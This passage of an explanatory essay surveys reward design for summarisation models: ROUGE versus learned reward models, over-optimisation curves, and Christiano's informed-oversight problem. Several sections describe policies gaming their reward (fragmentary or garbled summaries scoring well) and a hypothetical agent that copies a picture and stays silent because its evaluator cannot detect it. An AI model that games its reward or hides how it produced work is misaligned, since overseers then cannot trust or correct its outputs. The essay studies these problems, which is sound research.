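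| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. For an article about a Formula 1 race that Jenson Button had been unable to start, its summary included "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." before trailing off into single words and stray full stops. The reference reported that Hamilton had out-qualified Rosberg and finished ahead of him all season, so the fragments shared many of its words. This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's scored 42. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts pairs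 of words, as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

The mixture combined both losses:

L = γ × L_RL + (1 − γ) × L_imitation, with γ = 0.9984

The imitation loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words a person wrote. The two losses are on different scales, so the imitation loss can matter even with a weight of 0.16 per cent. Adding it made the summaries readable again but lost part of the gain in ROUGE. It worked by keeping the model close to human prose, without improving the reward. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding the omitted attributes constant.

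This did not make the summaries accurate. The mixed model's summary of the race report contains the claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". Paulus and colleagues did not ask for a separate rating of accuracy, so we can't tell from their results how common such errors were.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

ROUGE became popular because its average over many articles usually ranks summarisation systems in roughly the order that people do. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score that identifies the better of two summaries of the same article.

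ROUGE can be much more reliable for comparing systems than for comparing individual summaries, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one system's summaries deserve 1 point more than another's, and each ROUGE score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. When the scores are averaged over 500 articles, most of the error cancels out, and the better system scores higher 94 per cent of the time. For a single pair of summaries, the better one scores higher only 53 per cent of the time.

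In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues measured how well ROUGE ranks individual summaries. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles, each rated by five crowd workers. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was 0.29. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two for its article. Only 39 per cent of the summaries that ROUGE-1 scored as good met this definition. Most large collections make the problem worse because they have just one reference per article, and a second reference might have used different words.

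They then trained a model to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference summary. On held-out summaries, its predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, and 56 per cent of its picks were good. This modest accuracy was enough to improve training. Böhm and colleagues took an existing system that selects sentences and rephrases them, and trained the selection step on either ROUGE-L or the learned reward. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 with ROUGE-L and 2.20 with the learned reward, although the learned reward gave lower ROUGE scores. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-L version contained repetition, compared with two from the learned-reward version.

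The sample is small, but the comparison is clean because little changed apart from the reward. The learned reward still needed some hand-written additions. Böhm and colleagues capped these summaries at 1.2 times the length of the reference, roughly the length the original system produced. In a second system, which only extracts sentences, they added half a point to the reward for each of the article's first three sentences that the summary included. They chose that amount by trying several and reading the results, the same kind of trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in driving research.

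In one of their tests, ROUGE failed even to rank whole systems as people did. Five people rated three sentence-extraction systems' summaries of 30 articles, and their ratings put the systems in the reverse of the ROUGE-1 order. Böhm and colleagues attribute this to length, because the system with the best ROUGE score wrote the longest summaries and ROUGE tends to reward longer summaries in that length range.

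### Answering questions from the summary

A designer can also try to write a better formula. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, reasoned that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. Their program takes a sentence from the article, hides a name in it, and has a question-answering model look for the missing name in the summary. One score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, and a second measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer.

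Scialom and colleagues compared these scores with the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The probability score had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. For ROUGE-L, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.18. A score for novelty, which other researchers had used as a reward to encourage abstraction, was negatively correlated with both readability and relevance.

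They then built a reward as a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and the two question scores. In one version all three weights were 1, and in another they fitted the weights to human ratings. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 50 articles:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
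| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

With the same three terms in the formula, summaries trained with the fitted weights scored a full point higher on readability than those trained with equal weights. The question scores can be computed without a reference summary, so Scialom and colleagues could train on articles that nobody had summarised. When they added the test articles to this training, relevance rose to 6.80.

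All these models mixed the reward with imitation in training, including the one that scored 2.14 for readability. The mixture that had worked for Paulus and colleagues therefore did not reliably prevent the damage in a different model. However, some of the difference in readability between the rewards may come from the weight given to imitation. Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for the rewards with questions, which gives imitation far more weight than the 0.9984 they seem to have kept for ROUGE.

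The question reward also has an obvious gap, since it can give credit to a summary that gets an event wrong. If the captain has a name, hiding it produces the question "Who forgives his brother?" A summary that names him but says he never forgives his brother still contains the answer. A programmer could add questions about whether events happened, but would then need a way to choose the events that matter.

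### Learning from comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the formula with a reward model. The OpenAI team, led by Christiano, used Reddit posts, whose writers often add a one-sentence summary. It kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. Labelers read a post and two summaries and chose the better one, and the team collected 64,832 such comparisons.

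The reward model started as a copy of a language model that could already summarise posts. The researchers added a final layer that outputs a single number r, then trained it to minimise this loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the difference between two summaries' scores into a probability, so a lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring summary. If the labeler chooses it, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeler chooses the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as hard. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so the researchers shifted the finished scores to give the reference summaries an average of zero.

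They then trained a policy on these scores with a KL penalty:

R = r(summary) − β × log(p_new(summary) / p_start(summary))

Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their main results. If training has made a summary 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1000, or about 0.35 points. The reward model's score for that summary must be higher by at least as much to offset the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from writing the same thing every time and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

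Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. For an imitation model ten times larger, the figure was 43 per cent. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labelers still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time.

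### ROUGE on better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how often different scores were higher for the summary in a pair that a labeler preferred. Choosing at random would match the labeler half the time. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a score could not succeed just by being higher for the better model's summaries.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model | Another labeler |
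|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, imitation | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On the best model's summaries, ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences no better than chance, and choosing the longer summary worked better. Labelers also agreed with each other less often on these summaries, so some of ROUGE's decline came from harder comparisons. But the reward model still matched the labelers 62 per cent of the time, about as often as they matched one another. Current language models write much better summaries than any of these, and the results give no reason to expect ROUGE to work better on them.

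Unlike ROUGE-1, the reward model could also usually detect when the researchers had swapped the roles of the people in a summary. It scored the original higher than the altered version in about 97 per cent of cases.

To see what happens when a score is the target, the researchers had the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, requires no further training, which makes it easy to swap one score for another. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but their quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

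ROUGE also depends on good references. In the CNN and Daily Mail collection, labelers rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Most of the gap came from length, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher after the researchers corrected for it. The researchers then examined 20 articles for which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 cases the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The references were probably highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. A policy that got a perfect ROUGE score would reproduce these faults.

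### The labelers' judgement and its price

The quality of a reward model is limited by the quality of the judgements it learns from. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, and the model learned to copy most of its text from the source. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained labelers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. On one set of comparisons, labelers eventually agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time.

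The labelers' instructions list six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and purpose, roughly in order of importance, but give no fixed rules for trading them off. One post was by a bride anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered most of her worries but wrongly added doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The reward model also learns from divided judgments like this one.

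The work took thousands of labeler hours and considerable time from the researchers. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, improving it by five points would take more than 20 times as much data, though a larger model would also help.

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labelers spend as much time writing good summaries for an imitation model to learn from as they spent comparing summaries. The 61 per cent result therefore doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them.

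### Flaws in the learned reward

The reward model also had faults, including a bias towards longer summaries. The researchers asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Both preferred the edited version 89 per cent of the time when the edit made the summary longer. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model did so only 63 or 66 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures).

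Other mistakes reflect the training data. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, and many of the writers wanted advice. When the researchers added a pointless "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers had not asked for advice, the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. The larger model usually scored the original higher. In another case, a labeler corrected a summary that said the writer had lost a good friend, when a frightened friend had smashed the writer's phone. The correction lowered the reward by 0.64 points.

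Training can amplify such errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies on an earlier version of the reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the predicted quality kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

By then the policy's summaries had a distinctive style. For a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of question marks, some swearing and a plea for help. The misspelling "postponees" also appears in its summaries of a post about a landlord and a broken fridge and another about someone looking for work. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. This policy had a KL divergence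 of 250 from the starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the policies behind the main results.

### How over-optimisation grows

To trace the rise and fall in detail, researchers would have to ask people to judge summaries from many policies at many stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, avoids this expense by using a model in place of the labelers. A "gold-standard" reward model makes the comparisons, and a second reward model learns from them. The researchers optimise a policy on the second model's scores and use the gold model to measure the true result. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a simple curve:

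R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the learned reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The curve peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level when log d = a/b, so the second value of d is always e, or about 2.7, times the first. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks about 1.5 points above its starting level at a KL divergence of about 55, and falls back to that level at about 400.

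The formula could help a designer decide when to stop, but only after they have measured a and b for their reward model. Measuring them requires either human judgements at several stages of training or a gold model that the designer trusts.

Gao and colleagues found that larger policies started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. They over-optimised by about as much as smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks exploited a faulty reward that smaller ones could not. Language models of both sizes may already be capable enough to find a reward model's errors, or the gap between two similar reward models may be easier to exploit gradually than a fault in a hand-written formula.

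They also found that the KL penalty let a policy score higher on the learned reward model at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their set-up, the penalty seems to have had mainly the same effect as stopping training earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by measuring distance differently, so the finding may not apply to every penalty.

All the numbers depend on a fixed gold model that Gao and colleagues used in place of people. Its judgments are more consistent than people's, and it may share blind spots with the reward model trained on them. Real over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than their curves suggest. The rise and fall itself is better supported, because Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human labelers.

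Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that these methods over-optimise too, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The formula from 2022 fits the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse, evidently because training could still exploit other biases.

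In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) combine the scores of several reward models. An answer that scores well because of an error in one model may score poorly on the others. If four models score a strange summary 6, 6, 5 and 1, the average is 4.5, but a cautious designer could use the lowest score, 1. This works less well for errors that the models share. If they were all trained on the preferences of labelers who liked long summaries, they will probably all score long summaries too highly.

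The best evidence that a learned reward is a better proxy than word overlap comes from two tests that changed little except the score. Böhm and colleagues trained the same sentence-selection system twice, and Stiennon and colleagues ran a best-of-N comparison. These studies didn't compare a reward model with Scialom's question-based reward, so they don't show how close a more careful formula could get to a learned reward. They also relied on people who could read the entire source before choosing. The Reddit posts OpenAI used were at most 512 tokens long, and a novel can be several hundred times longer.

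## Why judging an answer can take more knowledge than producing it

The labelers who compared Reddit summaries could read everything the model had read. A judge often has less information than the system being judged, and Christiano argued in 2016 that in that case even a judge who is smarter than the system can give the wrong rewards.

In Christiano's set-up, an agent, A, acts in some environment and leaves a transcript of what it did. An evaluator, H, gives the transcript a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes A to maximise that reward. H is smarter than A and makes good decisions, and the designer may consult H any number of times and use any other tool. The problem is to find a way of scoring that makes good behaviour A's best strategy. Dewey expected reward design to get harder as systems become more capable, but Christiano's difficulty arises even when the agent is less capable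 than the evaluator.

He considers three approaches. H can score what A does, A can learn to imitate H, or a program can infer H's goals from H's behaviour and use them as the reward.

### A copied picture

Christiano calls the scoring approach direct supervision, which includes comparing two attempts as well as scoring each one. Suppose somebody asks A for an original picture, and A changes a few details of an existing one. A only had to look at one picture, but H, however clever, has to compare the result with every picture A could have copied to find out whether it is original.

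Direct supervision therefore works only if H is better informed than A about whether A's action is good. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site, the condition is that H's score must be an efficient estimate of the action's real value relative to A. Roughly:

E_A[score(y)] = E_A[value(y)] for every action y

E_A is the average A expects given everything it knows. H may be wrong, even badly, about a particular picture, as long as A cannot predict the direction of the error. If A can predict it, A can earn more by choosing actions that H overrates.

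Some invented numbers show how copying wins. An original picture by A is worth 0.8. A copy of a masterpiece would be worth 1 if it were original, but as a copy it is worth 0.2. H can't recognise copies and assumes that one picture in ten is a copy, so the scores are:

original: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

copy: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

H could start treating every outstanding picture as a copy, but then an outstanding original would score 0.2 as well.

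The computation that produced the picture contains evidence about where the picture came from, but H does not see that computation. If A copies by accident and the copy scores 0.92, training makes copying more common.

### Invented and missing events

A judge who doesn't know the book can overrate a summary in the same way. If a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* says that Lydia runs away with Wickham, the judge can confirm it from one passage. Suppose the summary also says that Mr Bennet fights Wickham, which the model could have written without reading the book. The claim is plausible because Mrs Bennet worries that he will, and the judge has to know the rest of the book to rule it out.

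Omissions also take more knowledge to detect than to make. If a model leaves out Charlotte's marriage to Mr Collins, nothing in the remaining sentences shows that something is missing, so the evaluator has to compare the summary with every important event in the novel. In a book of 500 passages, an evaluator may need to read only one to confirm a true claim, but has to read all 500 to establish that nothing important is missing.

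Summaries of a novel are much easier to judge than pictures in one respect, because an evaluator can read the whole book once and then judge many summaries of it, whereas nobody can look at every picture. The main obstacle to judging summaries is therefore the time it takes to read the book. But an evaluator who skips the reading, or works from notes that leave out the same event as the summary, lacks the knowledge needed to judge the summary.

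### Imitating H and inferring H's goals

Christiano argues that A can't always avoid the difficulty of scoring by learning from H's example, because A may be unable to do what H does. For example, H can stack blocks into a tower quickly, and the tower stays up 99 per cent of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks the blocks quickly. A would do best to work slowly, but H never does, so A has no example to follow.

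One way to train an imitator is to reward it for fooling a discriminator, a second model used to distinguish A's behaviour from H's. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of attempts by each. If A always stacks quickly and fails, a perfect discriminator gives each collapse a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 1), or about 1 per cent, of being H's. If A stacks slowly and succeeds, the probability that the attempt is H's is zero. A therefore gets more reward for stacking quickly and failing.

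H could demonstrate a slower technique, but finding one that suits A may take a deep understanding of A's limitations and be much harder than building the tower. Christiano has proposed using the discriminator's output to help H behave more like A, which he calls "meeting halfway", but he isn't sure it can work. A commenter suggested starting with decisions that H finds very easy and making them harder until A reaches its limit.

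Language models can fail in much the same way. A model that has seen only part of a novel can imitate the confidence of people who have read the whole book, but it has to guess the ending. The best it can honestly write may be "the excerpt stops before the trial", but the human examples contain no such sentence.

Imitation doesn't solve the problem of the copied picture either. Telling an original from a copy is as hard for a discriminator as it is for H. The designer can't help by giving the discriminator a record of how A made the picture, because that would reveal whether the picture came from A or H, which the discriminator must not be told.

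The remaining approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for a reward function that H seems to be maximising and then trains A on it. But if H always builds perfect towers, H's behaviour doesn't show how to trade one flaw against another. Suppose the reward is:

R = w₁ × height + w₂ × stability

A tower that is both as tall and as stable as possible maximises R for any positive weights, so watching H build one gives no information about w₁ and w₂. A less skilled agent needs those weights because it may have to choose between height and stability. Similarly, an expert's flawless summaries don't show whether missing a subplot is worse than getting a date wrong.

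The designer can ask H about such choices, but the program then needs a model of how H's answers relate to H's goals, which is much more complex than fitting a reward to behaviour. Even if that succeeds, the result is usually a function that scores transcripts. Such a function is a direct supervisor, and it is no better than H at recognising a copied picture. Christiano considers this the more serious problem. A reward function defined over possible states of the world might avoid it, but only with an agent that plans using an explicit model of the world, and he did not know whether the most effective methods would work that way.

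### Showing the judge how the work was done

Christiano's main remedy is to give H the information it lacks about how A chose its action. If A used an attention mechanism, which selects parts of its input to focus on, the designer can simply tell H which painting A looked at. Providing the information is much harder if A memorised the painting during training and the painting's influence is spread through the network's weights.

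For such cases, he suggests training A to produce explanations that help H as much as possible, for example by pointing out similarities between its picture and pictures in its training data. But A also has an incentive to get a high score for the picture, and an honest explanation can lower that score.

William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses a version in which A maximises the sum of H's evaluation and a measure of how informative the explanation is. He points out that this gives A the wrong incentive whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation. In the picture example, a copy scores 0.92 if A says nothing and 0.2 if A admits copying. With a bonus of 0.6 for admitting it, the total is only 0.8, so A copies and says nothing. With a bonus of 0.8, the total is 1, so A copies and admits it. No size of bonus makes an original picture A's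 best choice, because A has nothing to disclose and the picture scores 0.74 either way, less than the 0.92 for an undisclosed copy.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, tries to discourage forbidden actions that H would rarely detect, by making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Suppose H checks a summary against one random passage out of 500, and only one passage would reveal that an event is missing. To make the average penalty 0.4, H would have to subtract 200 points whenever the check succeeds:

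(1/500) × 200 = 0.4

This is correct on average, but A would receive the penalty only about once in 500 faulty summaries, and might learn very little from such a rare and enormous number. Saunders assumes that A can model the modified reward correctly and that some piece of advice would always expose the fault. The second assumption holds for an omitted event, because H can turn to the passage where it happens, but it may not hold for an invented scene that contradicts nothing in the book.

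H could also refuse to reward anything that H doesn't understand. This is safer, but it discards useful behaviour. A may have learned from long experience that an action works, even though the reason is very hard to discover. H would have to give that action a low score.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, called the difference in information a major issue and considered it the strongest argument that alignment requires transparency. He found the objections to imitation and inferred goals quite strong, especially because Christiano had assumed a judge smarter than the agent, so he thought direct supervision was the most likely to succeed. He thought designers have to solve the problem if they train systems by optimising a reward signal, but might not have to if AI development moves to other methods.

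Another commenter doubted that explanations would help. If training rewards A for whatever convinces H, A can also use the explanation to exploit H's biases. Christiano hopes that H will not be fooled by an exploit once A has explained it. That depends on A giving the explanation and having the information to do so. A language model that invents a scene, for example, may have no internal record of inventing it.

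### Learning from a few expensive judgements

All these remedies make evaluation use more resources. H may have to search through pictures, study A's reasoning or consult many assistants before giving a single score. If one judgement uses ten times the resources of one run of the policy, the designer has to judge fewer than one run in ten for judging to use less in total than running the policy.

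This is why Christiano turns to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from many attempts but receives a reward for only a few of them. Easily computed measures can still help as hints. For example, a word-overlap score could guide a summariser early in training, while occasional careful judgements define its actual goal. The designer also has to evaluate only particular actions, and Christiano notes that evaluating one particular action is strictly easier than writing a fast function that evaluates every possible action.

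*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) showed that sparse judgements can be enough for some tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with their environment. A reward model trained on that feedback supplied all the agents' rewards. Learning from fewer judgements saves money but doesn't give the judge any more information, and the same project produced the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

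Christiano's proposal also faced the objection that a few evaluations might not narrow down the true reward enough, however efficiently the agent used them. For example, several reward functions could give the same scores to the judged summaries of detective stories but different scores to a summary of a family saga.

### The case that checking is easier

Many researchers start from the opposite premise. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean needing less labour, less effort or fewer insights. Their research programme depends on this assumption because, if it holds, people could train agents to do things that people cannot do themselves.

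They also draw an analogy with NP, a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. For instance, a traveller may want a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, using only existing roads. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders, and for every known method, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of towns. Checking a proposed route takes 20 steps. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, which supports the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

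The assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it has exceptions. To judge whether "yes" is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, for example, an evaluator has to work out the answer. Leike and colleagues think that also asking for an explanation makes judging easier again, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. They accept that people cannot judge some outcomes without help, such as machine code or the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

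One proposed solution is recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on a task they can judge, then use that agent to help them judge a harder one. One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading thousands of drafts would take people too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these tasks is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it.

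In this scheme, a person uses a book summary to help judge a novel. If the summary leaves out the chapter where the plot stops making sense, the person will reward a bad novel. Leike and colleagues warn that the assistants must between them cover every aspect of the result, because the new agent may optimise a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same risk for omitted attributes. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for gaps in the division. It was an open question whether small errors by the assistants grow into larger ones at the next level.

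The approach does offer a way to deal with missing events. Leike and colleagues compare tasks with logical formulas of increasing complexity, one of which is:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

For a summary, this could mean that some summary x survives every objection y. One agent writes the summary and another searches the novel for the most serious omission. The person only has to read the one passage that the critic cites, instead of 500, and decide whether it matters. Requiring the writer to cite a passage for every claim would help the person catch invented claims in the same way. But if the critic overlooks the omission, the person has no way of knowing.

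### What kind of answer the judge has to catch

Christiano's example and the premise of Leike and colleagues are less opposed than they seem, because they compare judging with different tasks. Painting a good original picture is probably harder than judging one, but copying a picture is easier than detecting the copy. Similarly, writing a faithful summary of a novel requires reading it, and someone who knows the book can judge the summary faster than they could write it. An unfaithful summary can be written without reading the novel, but the judge still has to read all of it. Training can produce either kind of summary, depending on which earns more reward.

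The analogy with NP is also weaker than it looks. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we can learn little from it about how common such problems are. For some other problems, producing an answer is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a short program that stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the product has exactly two prime factors, but this is very hard to confirm for somebody who sees only the product.

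A judge can avoid many of these cases by refusing answers that are hard to check. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program too complicated to understand, and someone who asks for a product of two primes can ask for the primes as well. This works when good answers with simple evidence exist. A summary can cite a page as evidence for each of its claims, but it can't cite a page to show that nothing important is missing.

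It is easy to find examples of work that takes less effort to check than to produce, because people tend to delegate work that they can check. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often expose a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, but neither reviewers nor investigators are expected to catch everything. In software security, a programmer can usually confirm a hole after somebody points it out, but fixing one hole after another doesn't prove that none remain. A critic that finds most omissions would still be very useful for training a summariser, because an occasional penalty can be enough to outweigh what the summariser gains by omitting events.

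More recent work has not settled the question. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku, crosswords and Instagram as examples of things that are easier to check than to produce. Instagram took engineers years to build, but anybody can quickly check that the site works. Sudoku is a stronger example than Instagram, because a completed grid contains everything needed to check it, whereas a visitor to a website can't see whether it stores passwords safely.

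*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that checking the agents' work has become harder than producing it. Every verifier is a proxy for what people intend, partly because people never state their intentions in full, and training widens the gap between the proxy and the intention. The paper judges verifiers by whether they scale, measure the right thing and withstand optimisation, and treats doing all three at once as the central challenge. Even though a computer can run code, which should make it easy to check, a program can pass nearly every test its developer can see and still fail the ones held back, as *SpecBench* showed.

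## Summarising whole books: what human judgement costs

Christiano and Leike jointly managed OpenAI's 2021 project to train language models to summarise whole books. It ran into the problem they had both written about, because labelers would have needed more than 12 hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to train a model on human judgements without asking labelers to read whole books.

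### Summaries of summaries

Their method is task decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to do or judge. For books, a fixed program does the splitting:

1. If a text is short enough, usually around 600 tokens, the model summarises it directly.
2. If it is longer, the program cuts it into chunks, preferably at natural breaks such as the end of a chapter, and applies the same procedure to each chunk.
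3. The program joins the chunks' summaries in order, and the model summarises the result.

An average book produced about 200 passages. The model wrote a summary of up to 128 tokens for each one, and the program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, which left about 20 texts for the next level. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the whole book, of up to 384 tokens. The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense by itself, so the model also received as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

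The result is a tree of tasks, called nodes. Every node has the same form, so one model can handle them all. To collect training data, the researchers picked a node, had an existing model write the summaries below it, and gave the joined text to a labeler. The labeler either wrote a summary of that text or compared summaries by the model. The model was trained to imitate the labelers' summaries. The comparisons were used to train a reward model, much as in the work on Reddit posts, and reinforcement learning then raised the predicted reward.

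Each node had its own reward, so a passage summary received no extra reward for being useful further up the tree. If a passage mentions a locked drawer that becomes important twenty chapters later, a summary that omits the drawer can still get a high score.

Labelers began with the opening passages of each book, then added the summary that combines them, and moved on to the whole tree only once the model did reasonably well. This order mattered because the upper nodes summarise text the model wrote, and its writing changed a little after every round of training. The upper nodes therefore received texts unlike those in the earlier training data.

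### The cost in labelers' time

Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to summarise it, about 780 minutes in total. Tasks in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes each, and those at the bottom took less. Wu and colleagues estimate that a whole book takes over 50 times as long as one task. The time needed for 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would therefore have covered at most 2,000 books.

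For a single passage, the estimated times in minutes were:

written summary: 2.5 reading + 4 writing = 6.5

comparison: 2.5 / 3 reading + 1.5 judging ≈ 2.3

Labelers usually compared three pairs of summaries for each passage, so the reading time for comparisons is divided by three. In practice they were even faster, taking about 1.8 minutes per comparison.

Summarising one book by decomposition takes people longer than summarising it directly. If labelers wrote all 200 passage summaries themselves, they would need 200 × 6.5 = 1,300 minutes, or almost 22 hours, before starting on the upper levels. Reading the book and summarising it directly takes about 13 hours. The method saves time because labelers do only a sample of the tasks and the model learns to do the rest. Even models trained only on the opening passages and the summary that combines them could summarise entire books.

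The timings also help show whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them, which the Reddit experiment did not settle. Wu and colleagues tested this on opening passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than imitating 20,000 written summaries. By the estimated times, the mixture takes about 1,470 hours of work and the written summaries alone take about 2,170. With half as much data, the two approaches gave similar results, so comparisons had a larger advantage once the model could already write decent summaries.

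### Forty books from 2020

For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, summarised it, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per labeler per book, the reading alone took about 960 hours.

More than 5 per cent of the summaries by the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's were far worse. Reinforcement learning gave the large model a clear advantage over imitation alone, and gave the 6-billion-parameter model a smaller one.

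The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed one character's actions to another. It also had trouble picking out what was important, and one summary of Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like a list of events, and the model struggled particularly with books that had flashbacks or several timelines. All six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest ratings, which fits the researchers' view that novels are especially hard to summarise.

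The whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the model's work at any single level of the tree. A model can therefore do fairly well on every kind of task that labelers check and still produce a poor summary of the book.

### What got lost between the passages

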